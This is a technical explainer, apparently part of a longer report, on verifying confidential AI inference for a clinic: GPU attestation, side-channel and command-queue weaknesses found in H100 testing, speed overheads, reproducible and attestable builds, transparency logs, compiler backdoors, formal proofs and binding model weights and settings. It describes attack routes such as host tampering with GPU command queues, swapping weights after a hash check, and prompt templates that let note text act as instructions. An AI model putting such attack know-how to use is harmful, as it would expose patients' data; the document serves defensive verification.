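A request for Intel's token can also omit a GPU. A request can cover up to eight GPUs, and one field in the token shows whether all the GPUs in the request passed. If the model runs on two GPUs but the request lists only one, that field can still be true. The clinic's policy should therefore check the number of GPUs as well as the result for each.

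### An online or a local verifier

NVIDIA's online verifier compares the GPU's measurements with the reference values on NVIDIA's servers and returns a signed result. NVIDIA's documentation calls this option *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. Since the clinic already relies on NVIDIA for the root key and the reference values, letting NVIDIA do the comparison requires little extra trust. The main drawback is availability. Intel warns that its own service returns no token if NVIDIA's is down, and that the nonce can expire during a long delay.

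A local verifier does the comparison on the customer's side. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, it still fetches reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA, so it cannot work offline by itself. For isolated sites, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that keeps copies of this data on the premises and requires an agreement with NVIDIA. The clinic should check the dates of these copies, as it does for Intel's.

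As with the processor's report, the operator should not control a local verifier. The clinic should run the verifier itself or require it to be part of the virtual machine's measured software. If the clinic uses the online service instead, it should check the result's nonce and NVIDIA's signature.

### What the H100 study found

Gu and colleagues tested one H100 attached to a confidential virtual machine on a server with AMD processors. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, replaced some software libraries with modified versions, and inspected shared memory from the host. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

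To test the GPU's firewall, researchers read the 16-megabyte address window for control registers four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, first with confidential mode off and then with it on.

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The firewall clearly hides most registers, but the 99.78 percent figure doesn't measure how much it protects, because a zero can mean either that the register is hidden or that nothing exists at that address. The host can still read 1,042 fields, or 0.02 percent, and no public documentation explains what each one does. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what these fields do and why they must stay readable.

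The driver sends commands to the GPU System Processor through queues in shared memory. It encrypts each command's contents but not its header, which includes the sequence number and length. The positions at which each side will next read and write are also visible. An attacker on the host can easily find the queues by scanning memory page by page for a value that equals its own address, because the first entry in the queues' address table is the table's own address.

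An attacker can use the headers to see when the driver issues commands and can often identify the type of longer commands. Changing the read and write positions might also make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. The researchers present this as a possible way to disrupt a computation and recommend encrypting the headers as well. They also timed 4,394 memory transfers and found that 4,096-byte transfers took noticeably longer than transfers of 256 bytes or less, so timing can reveal something about a transfer's size.

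These leaks do not expose the text of the patient's note. But the study could not fully confirm how the note is protected, because the note travels through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, and key parts of CUDA are closed source. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides some evidence. While a Blackwell GPU sent 8.25 gibibytes of data to a virtual machine, the virtual machine's decryption function processed 8.44 gibibytes. This suggests the GPU encrypted essentially everything it sent back, although the benchmark was not designed as a security audit.

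### What confidential mode costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential inference and so benefits from low overhead figures, but their design is careful. They ran each workload with and without protection on the same server, disks and B200 GPUs, changing only the GPU's confidential mode and the virtual machine's Intel TDX protection. They also restarted the system between runs, after an early uncontrolled run had shown a 16 percent loss on a workload that actually lost about 2 percent.

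| Workload | B200 GPUs | Throughput lost (for training, extra time) |
|---|---|---|
| 72-billion-parameter model, patched software | 1 | Within 1% of zero at every load tested |
| 229-billion-parameter model, long answers | 4 | 1.5% |
| The same model and answer length | 8 | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sessions |
| 8-billion-parameter model, unpatched software | 1 | About 35 to 39% |
| Training in 16-bit arithmetic, 41 billion parameters | 8 | 13% |
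| Training a tuned model of about 43 billion parameters | 8 | 11% |
| Training in 8-bit arithmetic, 41 billion parameters | 8 | 24% |

They put the overhead at about 1 to 3 percent for well-configured inference and 10 to 13 percent for training on eight GPUs. The 8-bit training run falls outside that range, and they recommend 16-bit arithmetic for confidential training.

The GPU's arithmetic hardly slows down at all. Most of the loss on a single GPU comes from handing it work, because each handover crosses an encrypted command channel and takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In one test with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, each generation step needed about 185 handovers:

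185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that takes 4.51 milliseconds without protection. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of operations and submitting it to the GPU all at once. In a synthetic test, this method reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

The 35 to 39 percent loss instead comes from copying new tokens (words or pieces of words) from the GPU back to the processor after each step. Normally this copying overlaps with the next step, but in confidential mode the serving program has to wait for it. At the highest load, GPU utilization fell from 74 to 57 percent. Moving the copying to a separate worker thread removes nearly all of the loss, so a provider that quotes a low loss should also state which software version it runs.

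With several GPUs, the loss also depends on the length of the answer. On the eight-GPU system, it fell from 14.4 percent for answers of 256 tokens to 1.1 percent for answers of 2,048. A request for a short summary of a long note therefore has one of the larger losses. The clinic's model is close in size to the 72-billion-parameter one, which avoided this loss by running in compressed form on a single GPU.

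Other measurements vary. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent on B300 GPUs with optimized software. Yin and Wang's *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports losses of 13 to 27 percent on two Blackwell systems, one of which also used B300s. Yin and Wang work for the rental company Phala, which has no interest in exaggerating the losses. They too attribute the losses mainly to traffic between the processor and the GPU, so software probably accounts for much of the difference between the two papers' results. A provider that has not tuned its software should expect losses closer to Yin and Wang's.

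Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation or start-up takes. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to individual requests. It would add delay if the clinic demanded a fresh report for every note. Loading the model also takes longer with protection on, though the delay is minor for a machine that runs all day. At the transfer rates Asad and Grunseid give for one comparison, 3.5 gigabytes per second with protection and 51.6 without, the clinic's 140 gigabytes of weights would take 40 seconds to load instead of about 3.

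### Several GPUs and trusted input and output

The clinic's weights do not fit in one H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe Protected PCIe, a mode for using several Hopper GPUs together. It works only on certain eight-GPU servers and assigns all eight GPUs to one virtual machine. It encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but not traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Someone able to tap the NVLink links or the switches between them could read or alter data passing between GPUs.

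Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic, with up to eight GPUs per virtual machine. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, encryption reduced bandwidth by 10 to 18 percent and made small writes between GPUs take about four times as long. A single B200 would be simpler for the clinic. Its 183 gigabytes of usable memory can hold the whole model, with 43 gigabytes left for working data.

When a computation uses several GPUs, the attestation chain should also cover the switches that connect them. NVIDIA's *Advanced Documentation* lists attestation claims for its NVSwitch chips separately from those for GPUs. Yin and Wang ran isolated workloads for several customers at once on a B300 server, but they identify attestation of the links and switches as a gap for production systems.

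Trusted input and output would replace the staging buffers. It relies on the TDISP standard, which governs how a device joins a confidential virtual machine, and the IDE standard, which encrypts traffic on the PCIe bus. A trusted component on the processor side checks the GPU's identity and measurements and passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which accepts or rejects the device. An accepted GPU can read and write private memory directly, while the processor's hardware blocks devices that the virtual machine has not accepted. This would bind the GPU to the machine more directly than a hash in the report data can.

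The processor, the GPU and the software must all support these standards. Gu and colleagues note that Linux gained initial support for PCIe encryption and device authentication in February 2026, but that NVIDIA's driver still used staging buffers on Hopper and Blackwell. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the hardware and driver support they needed was not yet shipping.

### Other accelerators

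A provider that runs the model on other chips, such as Google's TPUs, cannot use NVIDIA's certificates, report format or reference values. It would need equivalents from the chip's maker and a verifier that can check them. Without these, the clinic's chain covers the CPU but not the chip that runs the model. Intel's documentation for composite attestation lists only NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs as supported.

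Researchers have also designed confidential computing for other accelerators, including intelligence processing units and neural processing units. Gu and colleagues observe that designers generally have more freedom to modify these chips than to modify commercial GPUs. Graviton, an early proposal for protected GPUs, predates NVIDIA's confidential mode and could be tested only in emulation because NVIDIA's hardware was closed. A later system, SAGE, uses software to establish a root of trust on an unmodified GPU, with an Intel SGX enclave as the local verifier.

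## Linking a measurement to source code

In the report the clinic checked earlier, the measurement began with 9c41 and matched the reference value. But if the model provider supplied that value, the match shows only that the machine runs the program the provider named, and that program could keep a copy of every patient's note. In *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, writes that a software hash is meaningful only when someone links it to something real, such as an audit.

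Auditors read source code, but the processor measures the binary, the machine code that a compiler produces from the source. So the clinic needs evidence that the binary whose measurement is 9c41… was compiled from the source the auditors read.

### Building the program again

Compiling the source a second time gives the most direct evidence that it produced the measured program. A build is reproducible if everyone who starts from the same source, tools and instructions gets the same output, bit for bit. An auditor who rebuilds the program and gets the attested measurement no longer has to trust the provider's build machine. Because the comparison uses hashes, a build that differs by even one bit fails the check.

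Two builds of the same source often differ. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) divides the causes into uncontrolled inputs and non-determinism. Uncontrolled inputs are things the build picks up from its surroundings, such as the date or the name of the folder it runs in. Non-determinism means the build itself varies from run to run, for instance because a compiler generates random identifiers. Running the build in a sanitized environment helps control the inputs but mostly doesn't help with non-determinism.

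Meta has built a Linux kernel reproducibly as a step towards a reproducible kernel for WhatsApp's TEE. A standard kernel build embeds the time, the user and machine names, a version string and a time-stamped archive of header files, and it signs its modules with a key generated for that build. Lilly (2026), in *Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE*, describes building the kernel twice and comparing hashes of about 4,800 compiled files to find which ones differed. Lilly set the time and names to constants and switched off the header archive, the automatic version suffix and module signing. In the end, all the compiled files and the finished kernel matched. But this was the public kernel, without the additional patches in Meta's production version.

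To recompute the measurement of the clinic's whole virtual machine, an outsider has to do the following:

1. Get the source at the exact version, with a file that lists every dependency by its hash.
2. Recreate the build environment, including the compiler version and sometimes the folder path.
3. Build every file that counts towards the launch measurement, such as the kernel.
4. Compute the expected measurement from these with a tool such as sev-snp-measure.
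5. Compare the result with the measurement in the signed report.

The measurement covers programs on a disk that the machine mounts later only if the measured files contain that disk's hash. On Intel TDX, an outsider checking the measurement must also work out the expected values of the run-time registers.

Tools such as Nix, which identifies every dependency and build tool by a hash, handle much of the second step. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) describes building images for AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, with Nix instead of Amazon's standard tool, so that the same source always gives the same measurements. But Nix cannot make a compiler deterministic, so its users still have to compare the outputs.

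Few deployed systems have measurements that outsiders can reproduce from source code. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 TEE deployments, mostly on Intel SGX. Only 27 offered both source code and a reference value to check it against. The researchers compiled 25 of these and reproduced seven measurements from public documentation alone. They matched three more after the developers supplied missing details, but could not reproduce the measurements for the other 91 percent of the 115 deployments.

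The missing details were often trivial. A rebuild of CCF, a Microsoft framework, matched the original once the developers disclosed the folder in which they had built it. Gramine, a compatibility layer for SGX, matched only when built in a Debian 11 environment, although its documentation named Ubuntu 22.04. For other projects, a match was impossible. The SGX version of Secret Network, a blockchain platform, includes a signature made with an undisclosed key, so users can read the source but cannot confirm that the running program came from it.

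Three of seven non-academic projects that used tools such as Nix were reproducible, compared with three of 57 that named no main build system. Seven is a small sample, and many of the 115 projects are not commercial services, so the 91 percent figure may not hold for AI providers. Still, 10 of the 12 developers whom Wilde and colleagues interviewed did not prioritize reproducibility or did not consider it. A clinic should explicitly ask for a reproducible build. It doesn't need to rebuild the code itself, since a few skilled outsiders can do that and publish the value they get.

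### What signed provenance shows

When nobody can rebuild a program, the next best evidence is provenance, a record of how someone built it. The 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds shows why the build needs evidence of its own. According to *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025), attackers broke into the company's build server and added code to its updates. The source repository never changed, so a source audit would not have found the added code.

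Several overlapping standards cover such records. In-toto defines a format for a signed statement. The statement has a subject, which gives the hash of a file, and a predicate, which contains claims about that file. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, defines a predicate for builds that names the source version, the build instructions and the build service. It also grades build services:

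- At level 1, provenance exists, but anyone could have written it.
- At level 2, a hosted build service generates the provenance and signs it.
- At level 3, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key out of reach of the build scripts.

A higher level makes the record harder to forge. It has no bearing on the quality of the code.

With Sigstore, developers don't have to protect a signing key for years. A developer or an automated build logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account for a few minutes. The developer or build signs the release with that key, and a public log records the signature. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force, extends this logging to any signed statement about a product, including an audit. A transparency service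 checks who issued the statement, applies its registration policy, adds the statement to a log and returns a signed proof of registration.

| Signed item | Signer | What a valid signature shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLSA provenance in an in-toto statement | Build service | The service claims to have built the file with this hash from this source version | Whether the service was honest, and whether an attacker controlled it |
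| Sigstore certificate | Sigstore | Whoever held this key had logged in to this account | Whether a thief was using the account |
| SCITT proof of registration | Transparency service | The service accepted the statement and logged it | Whether the statement is true |
| Audit statement | Auditor | The auditor vouches for this source version | Whether the auditor missed something |

*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) objects that ordinary build records "prove only that some system made a statement". An intruder who controls the build service can have it sign false provenance. For the clinic, provenance from a level 3 service is much better than the provider's word, but the clinic then has to trust the build service instead.

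### Transparency logs

A provider could still compile a special version for one clinic, sign it correctly and never show it to anyone else. A transparency log, a public record to which entries can only be added, makes this hard to hide because the clinic refuses any program whose measurement is missing from the log.

Most such logs use a Merkle tree. The log operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one value remains. This value is the root, and the operator signs it together with the number of entries. The toy hash from the measured-boot example works here too: multiply the left value by 7, add the right value and keep the last two digits. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

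| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the entries | 12, 45, 30, 71, 08, 63, 27, 54 |
| Pairs | 29, 81, 19, 43 |
| Fours | 84, 76 |
| Root | 64 |

Suppose the third entry, with hash 30, is the clinic's program. To prove that the log contains it, the operator sends three values, 71, 29 and 76, and the clinic calculates:

7 × 30 + 71 = 281, which gives 81

7 × 29 + 81 = 284, which gives 84

7 × 84 + 76 = 664, which gives 64

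The result equals the signed root. If the program's hash were 31, the same three steps would end in 13, and the clinic would reject it. With a real hash function, nobody can feasibly find other values that lead to the same root.

A proof for a log of eight entries needs three hashes because 8 = 2³, and one for a log of 1,048,576 entries needs 20 because 1,048,576 = 2²⁰. At 32 bytes per hash, the larger proof takes 640 bytes, while the hashes of all the entries would take about 34 megabytes. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof.

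To check that the operator has not changed older entries, which an inclusion proof does not show, the clinic asks for a consistency proof between a root it saw before and the current one. Suppose it last looked when the log had four entries and the root was 84. The operator now sends 76, and the clinic calculates 7 × 84 + 76, which again gives 64, the current root. The old tree is therefore the left half of the new one, with all four entries unchanged. When the old size is not a power of two, the proof needs a few more hashes but stays short.

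A dishonest operator could keep two logs, one for the clinic with the special version in it and one for everyone else. Each would pass its own inclusion and consistency checks. This is called a split view, and the clinic cannot detect it alone. The usual defense is to use independent witnesses. Each witness remembers the last root it saw and signs a new one only after receiving a consistency proof. If the clinic requires signatures from four of five witnesses, two conflicting roots would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does.

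A log proves that a program was published, but not that anyone inspected it. The clinic's program could be in a log for a year without anyone reading its source. Still, the operator can't deploy a malicious version and then deny that it existed, because the evidence stays in the log for whoever looks later.

Someone still has to read the code, and its length matters a great deal. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a relay that passes requests to language models from inside a TEE. Its trusted path has only 851 lines. The researchers planted ten violations of its security rules and asked two commercially available AI coding agents to audit it. One agent found eight and the other found all ten. This is encouraging for small programs, but the clinic's virtual machine contains a Linux kernel and a GPU driver, which are far longer. For software of that size,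 the Trusted Computing Group suggests one thorough audit that all of a vendor's customers can rely on.

### Compiling inside a TEE

An attestable build replaces the second compilation with evidence about the first. Hugenroth and colleagues run the compiler itself inside a TEE, which works as follows:

1. The build service starts a fresh TEE from a public image whose measurement everyone can know.
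2. A small trusted program in the TEE, the Enclave Client, opens a sandbox, an isolated area for code that it does not trust.
3. The sandbox downloads the source and build instructions and passes their hash to the Enclave Client, which accepts only one such hash per build.
4. The build runs in the sandbox and produces the binary.
5. The sandbox passes on the binary's hash, and the hardware signs a report that covers the image's measurement, the source hash and the binary's hash.
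6. The service publishes the report in a transparency log.

The sandbox is necessary because build scripts can run any code, and a malicious script could otherwise replace the recorded source hash with the hash of harmless code. The binary's hash can safely come from the untrusted side because users check it against the file they receive.

Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves and compiled eleven projects, including the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five Debian packages that were not yet reproducible. Starting the enclave took about 42 seconds per build. Compiling everything took 1 hour 34 minutes, 14 percent longer than the 1 hour 22 minutes it took in a sandbox on an ordinary host. With a hardened sandbox that intercepts every request to the operating system, the time rose to 2 hours 14 minutes, 62 percent longer than on the ordinary host. Even the longer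 time is acceptable for a program that a provider compiles once and runs for weeks.

| | Reproducible build | Attestable build |
|---|---|---|
| How an outsider checks | Compile the source again | Verify one signature and a few hashes |
| What the outsider trusts | At least one independent rebuilder and that person's machine | The TEE's manufacturer and the image that runs the build |
| Work for developers | Remove every difference, in all dependencies too | Small changes to the build configuration |
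| Private source | Outsiders cannot check | The report can reveal only its hash |
| If an attacker steals the TEE's signing key | No effect | The attacker can forge build reports |

Reproducibility gives the stronger guarantee, but achieving it on large projects takes years of work. Debian took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image, and about 2 percent of the packages in its 2023 release were still not reproducible. An attestable build suits a provider that updates its serving software every week and depends on machine-learning libraries it does not control.

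The two methods also work together. The image that runs an attestable build has its own measurement, which someone must also link to source code. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend making the first such image reproducible. Arko and Asad do this in Kettle, a build tool from Confidential.ai, so that a verifier can rebuild the image from public source. Kettle puts the hash of an SLSA provenance document into the report data, and the report's signature can be traced to AMD or Intel. Kettle does not yet have an inner sandbox, so its recording program is more exposed to malicious build scripts than in the earlier design. Hugenroth and colleagues also propose running one reproducible build in TEEs from several manufacturers. If the outputs match, the clinic has to trust only one of the manufacturers, without deciding which.

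If the model provider wants to keep its serving code secret, *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an attestable build in which only hashes become public:

report data = H(H(source), H(build configuration), measurement of the binary)

The report certifies that building the source code that matches the first hash, with the configuration that matches the second, produced a binary with this measurement. The provider could show the source to an auditor in confidence, and the clinic could check that the auditor's statement contains the same source hash as the report.

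*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) proposes avoiding both the rebuilding and the TEE with a mathematical proof that a particular compiler turned a given source program into a given binary.

### A compromised compiler

All of these methods assume that the compiler translates the source faithfully. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson explained how a compiler could insert a backdoor that appears in no source code. The attacker first changes the compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. The attacker then makes it recognize its own source code and add both changes whenever it compiles a new version of the compiler. After compiling this modified compiler once, the attacker restores the clean source. Every compiler built from the clean source with the infected binary is still infected.

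In the clinic example, an infected compiler could turn the serving program's clean source into a program that also copies patients' notes. Rebuilding would not reveal the added code, because everyone who uses the same infected compiler gets the same measurement, 9c41…. An attestable build would not reveal it either, even though it would record the source and the output correctly.

David Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, brings in a second compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler's binary, s the source that supposedly produced it, and T an unrelated compiler that can also compile s:

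X₁ = T(s)

X₂ = X₁(s)

X₁ is the suspect compiler's source, s, compiled with T instead of the suspect binary A. Its bytes differ from A's because T generates different machine code, but it should behave as s prescribes. Compiling s with X₁ therefore produces the same binary, X₂, that an uncompromised compiler built from s would produce. If A is uncompromised and was compiled with itself, X₂ and A are identical bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's trap, the comparison fails because X₂ does not contain it.

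The test requires deterministic compilation, so it depends on the same work as reproducible builds. T may be slow or have bugs, as long as it does not contain the same trap. Hugenroth and colleagues point out that the method leaves open where to find such a compiler and a trustworthy machine to run it on. The Bootstrappable Builds project works on this problem by building modern systems from as little precompiled software as possible. Diverse double-compiling also cannot detect a backdoor written openly in s, so someone still has to read s to find it.

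### Proofs about the running code

People auditing code miss things, and they cannot check every input. In formal verification, someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, and a small program checks the proof. If the proof is about the binary rather than its source code, the clinic does not have to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives this as one reason to prove properties of finished x86 programs.

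AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs rule out crashes and memory errors for inputs under 64 megabytes on a model of a RISC-V processor. The clinic's server has an x86 processor, so it would need separate proofs for its own binaries. Those proofs would also have to cover a different property, because a program can leak a patient's note without crashing.

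*Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) addresses that property. Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's promise not to keep customers' requests. In November 2026, OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, removed 125 endpoints from its ZDR list after an investigation found privacy failures. That month, Phala disclosed that an attacker had been able to read inference requests even though the TEE hardware worked as designed. Kang's project, published in December 2026, has two designs.

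Verity is a service designed for verification that runs Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Its developers proved that a successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it returns through the encrypted channel of the client who made the request. This goes beyond memory safety. A language model stores intermediate results in a key-value cache, and if a service reuses that cache carelessly, one patient's record can influence the answer to another patient's request even though every memory access is valid.

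Bastion uses an existing program, llama2.c, without modifying it. The proof shows that the compiled program cannot create, change or delete files and can write its output only to one private pipe, a channel to another program. The proof holds for any weights with the layout of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, but it does not show that the program computes the model's answers correctly.

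Proofs of this kind hold for a mathematical model of the machine. They assume that the real processor and operating system behave like the model, that the TEE isolates the program and that the proof checker has no serious bug. Bastion's guarantee also doesn't cover what happens after the pipe, so the clinic has to trust or verify whatever program reads from it.

Attestation links the proof to the running copy of the program. The proof covers one executable, and the approved image contains that executable, so the clinic's policy lists the image's measurement. The attestation report shows that a genuine TEE started this image and contains the public key the program uses to communicate. The clinic's software checks both before encrypting the note to that key. If the executable were changed, the proof would no longer apply and this check would fail.

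The clinic's model is ten times the size of the one Bastion covers, and it runs on a GPU with a driver and libraries that neither proof includes. Researchers have begun to verify GPU kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic. *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* (Sutter, 2026) reports that a new tool proved 83 of 149 kernels correct and exposed 38 bugs.

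## Binding the model weights, settings and inputs

A serving program runs whichever model is on the disk, even if outsiders have audited the program, rebuilt it and verified it mathematically. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping this program generic, so that one image can load many models and contains no secrets for an attacker to extract. The launch measurement does not cover the weights, which are loaded after boot, often from storage that the cloud company controls.

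Putting the weights into the measured image would solve this, but each model change would then require a new image. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in TEEs, decided against it because most of the image is the same for every model.

### Getting the weights into the report

The measured image can contain the hash of the weights while the weights themselves stay outside. Tinfoil's tool, Modelwrap, works like this:

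1. Modelwrap downloads one exact version of a model from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and packs the files into a read-only disk image.
2. It builds a Merkle tree, the structure behind transparency logs, over the blocks of that image and gets a 32-byte root hash.
3. Tinfoil puts the root hash into the kernel's start-up options, which the launch measurement covers.
4. Whenever the serving program reads from the disk, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity checks each block against the root hash and returns an error if it doesn't match.

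Before the machine loads any weights, the report shows which ones it will accept. According to Tinfoil's documentation, the same model version and packing rules always produce the same root hash, so anyone can repeat the packing and compare the hashes.

Alternatively, the serving program can hash the weights as it loads them and write the hash to a run-time register or the report data. *Attestable Audit* proposes this for secret weights run by an open-source server. The verifier then has to trust the measured program to hash the weights correctly, because the hardware doesn't check the hash.

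A third option is to encrypt the weights and release the key only to approved code, which mainly protects the owner of the weights.

### The clinic's 140 gigabytes

The clinic's model has 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, and dm-verity typically works with blocks of 4,096 bytes:

70,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes

140 gigabytes ÷ 4,096 bytes ≈ 34.2 million blocks

34.2 million × 32 bytes ≈ 1.1 gigabytes of block hashes

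A tree that joins hashes in pairs needs 26 levels above the block hashes, because the number of blocks is slightly more than 2²⁵ (33.6 million) and less than 2²⁶ (67.1 million). Checking one block requires 26 neighboring hashes, or 832 bytes. The whole tree takes up about 2.2 gigabytes, because the upper levels together hold almost as many hashes as the lowest level.

In the tree described on the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page, each 4,096-byte block holds up to 128 hashes, so each node can have 128 children instead of two. The clinic's model needs 267,029 blocks of hashes at the lowest level, 2,087 at the next, then 17, then one. The tree has four levels instead of 26 and takes up 1.1 gigabytes, or 0.8 percent of the model's size. Tinfoil measured the same percentage on its own models.

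### Weights swapped after the check

Hashing the whole file once is simpler than building a tree. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) took about 27 seconds to hash a 15-gigabyte model and one short prompt and answer. At that rate, the clinic's model would take a little over four minutes. Repeating this for every note would be impractical, so *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses the result.

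A single hash of the weights file may not match the weights that run if the program reads the file once to hash it and again to load it. The operator controls the disk and can return the approved weights on the first read and altered ones on the second. The report would then contain the approved hash even though the program loaded the altered weights. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use attack.

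The loader in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) prevents the swap by copying the files into protected memory, hashing that copy, and passing the same bytes to the inference engine without reopening the files. This takes a lot of memory. With an 8-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per weight, the virtual machine used 29.3 of its 32 gibibytes. A program that lacks the memory for a full copy can hash each piece as it loads it onto the GPU, then reject all requests if the final hash is wrong.

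With dm-verity, the kernel checks every block it reads from the disk, so the operator gains nothing by waiting until after startup to tamper with the weights. Tinfoil found that these checks made loading a model from a fast disk take about 80 percent longer, a reasonable delay since a server usually loads its model once. Two of dm-verity's options weaken this protection, though. One checks each block only the first time it is read, so it misses later tampering. The other logs a bad block but still returns it to the program. An auditor should check that the measured configuration uses neither option.

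Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, dm-verity no longer sees them. Detecting changes there is a job for proof of execution.

### Releasing a key only to approved code

If the model's weights are secret, their owner can store them encrypted on the cloud company's disks and keep the key in a key management service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how the TEE gets the key:

1. The TEE opens an encrypted connection to the key service.
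2. It sends an attestation report that contains a newly made public key.
3. The key service checks the report against the owner's policy and encrypts the weights' key with that public key.
4. The TEE decrypts the key, and then the weights, in protected memory.

The policy has to identify the right program. Confidential.ai's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains why this is difficult with Kubernetes, which runs packaged programs, called containers, across many machines. In Confidential.ai's version, the launch measurement covers the machine but not the containers that start on it later. Two programs on one machine would have the same launch measurement, so either could fetch the other's key. The company therefore ties each key to a particular container image and its start-up arguments.

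Where the key service runs also matters. The cloud company's service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account can edit the policy and get the key without breaking any encryption. Running the service on the owner's machine avoids this, but the owner must write software that validates attestation reports correctly. Running it inside the TEE means storing the key there permanently, which is difficult if the TEE has no persistent storage.

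Strict policies also block harmless changes. An automatic update to a virtual machine used by Li and colleagues changed three entries in the machine's boot record. Intel's hardware and firmware were still up to date, but the verifier did not release the key. This is the right behavior, although a clinic that depends on the service will want its provider to approve updates before installing them.

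Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) recommends treating key release as a renewable lease that ends when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. The approved code must then erase its copy of the key, because the key service cannot delete it remotely.

Key release shows the clinic only that approved code received a key. The owner could have encrypted a smaller model with the same key, so the clinic still needs the attestation report to include a hash of the weights. If the weights are secret, the clinic cannot compute that hash itself, but it can check that today's hash matches last month's.

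### Everything else that decides the answer

Two machines with identical weights can give a patient's note very different summaries. The attestation chain has to cover the following items as well:

| Item | What it does | A change that the hash of the weights misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Turns text into the numbers the model reads | Two entries trade places, and the model reads one drug name as another |
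| Prompt template | Marks where the provider's text ends and the user's begins | The model takes a sentence in the note for an instruction |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions | The provider tells the model to favor one brand of drug |
| Adapter | Adds a small set of weights for a special task | The operator leaves it out |
| Quantization | Stores weights in fewer bits | The program loads the approved file and then compresses it in memory |
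| Sampling settings | Control how the program picks each token | A higher temperature makes unlikely words more common |
| Random seed | Fixes the random choices | The operator tries seeds until it likes the answer |
| Inference engine | Does the arithmetic and limits the input's length | The engine cuts off the end of a long note |

The adapter shows why hashing files is not enough. Li and colleagues use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the base weights unchanged and adds a correction in selected layers:

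output = W₀h + λB(Ah)

The layer outputs W₀h + λB(Ah), where h is the layer's input, W₀ holds the base weights, A and B are the adapter's two small matrices, and λ is a scale factor. If W₀h is 5 and B(Ah) is 1.5, then λ = 2 gives 8, and λ = 0 gives 5, the same as with no adapter. The files for A and B have the same hashes in both cases. In tests on two models, the researchers found that an adapter with λ = 0 produced exactly the same text as no adapter. Their loader therefore checks the scale factor as well as the files.

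Settings that stay the same across requests can go into the measured image or onto the disk that dm-verity protects. Tinfoil's root hash covers the model's configuration files as well as its weights. Anything that varies by request, such as the seed, belongs in the signed statement about the individual answer. For a chat, this statement also has to cover the earlier messages, because they are part of the input for each new answer. Chantasantitam and colleagues include a hash of the whole conversation for this reason.

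A hash of the settings is useful only if the clinic knows what the settings mean. *DiFR* (2025), a method for checking a model's output by recomputing it, requires the checker to know the provider's exact sampling procedure. The core of this procedure is typically a few dozen lines of code, so providers have little excuse not to publish it.

### Who signed a model and which model ran

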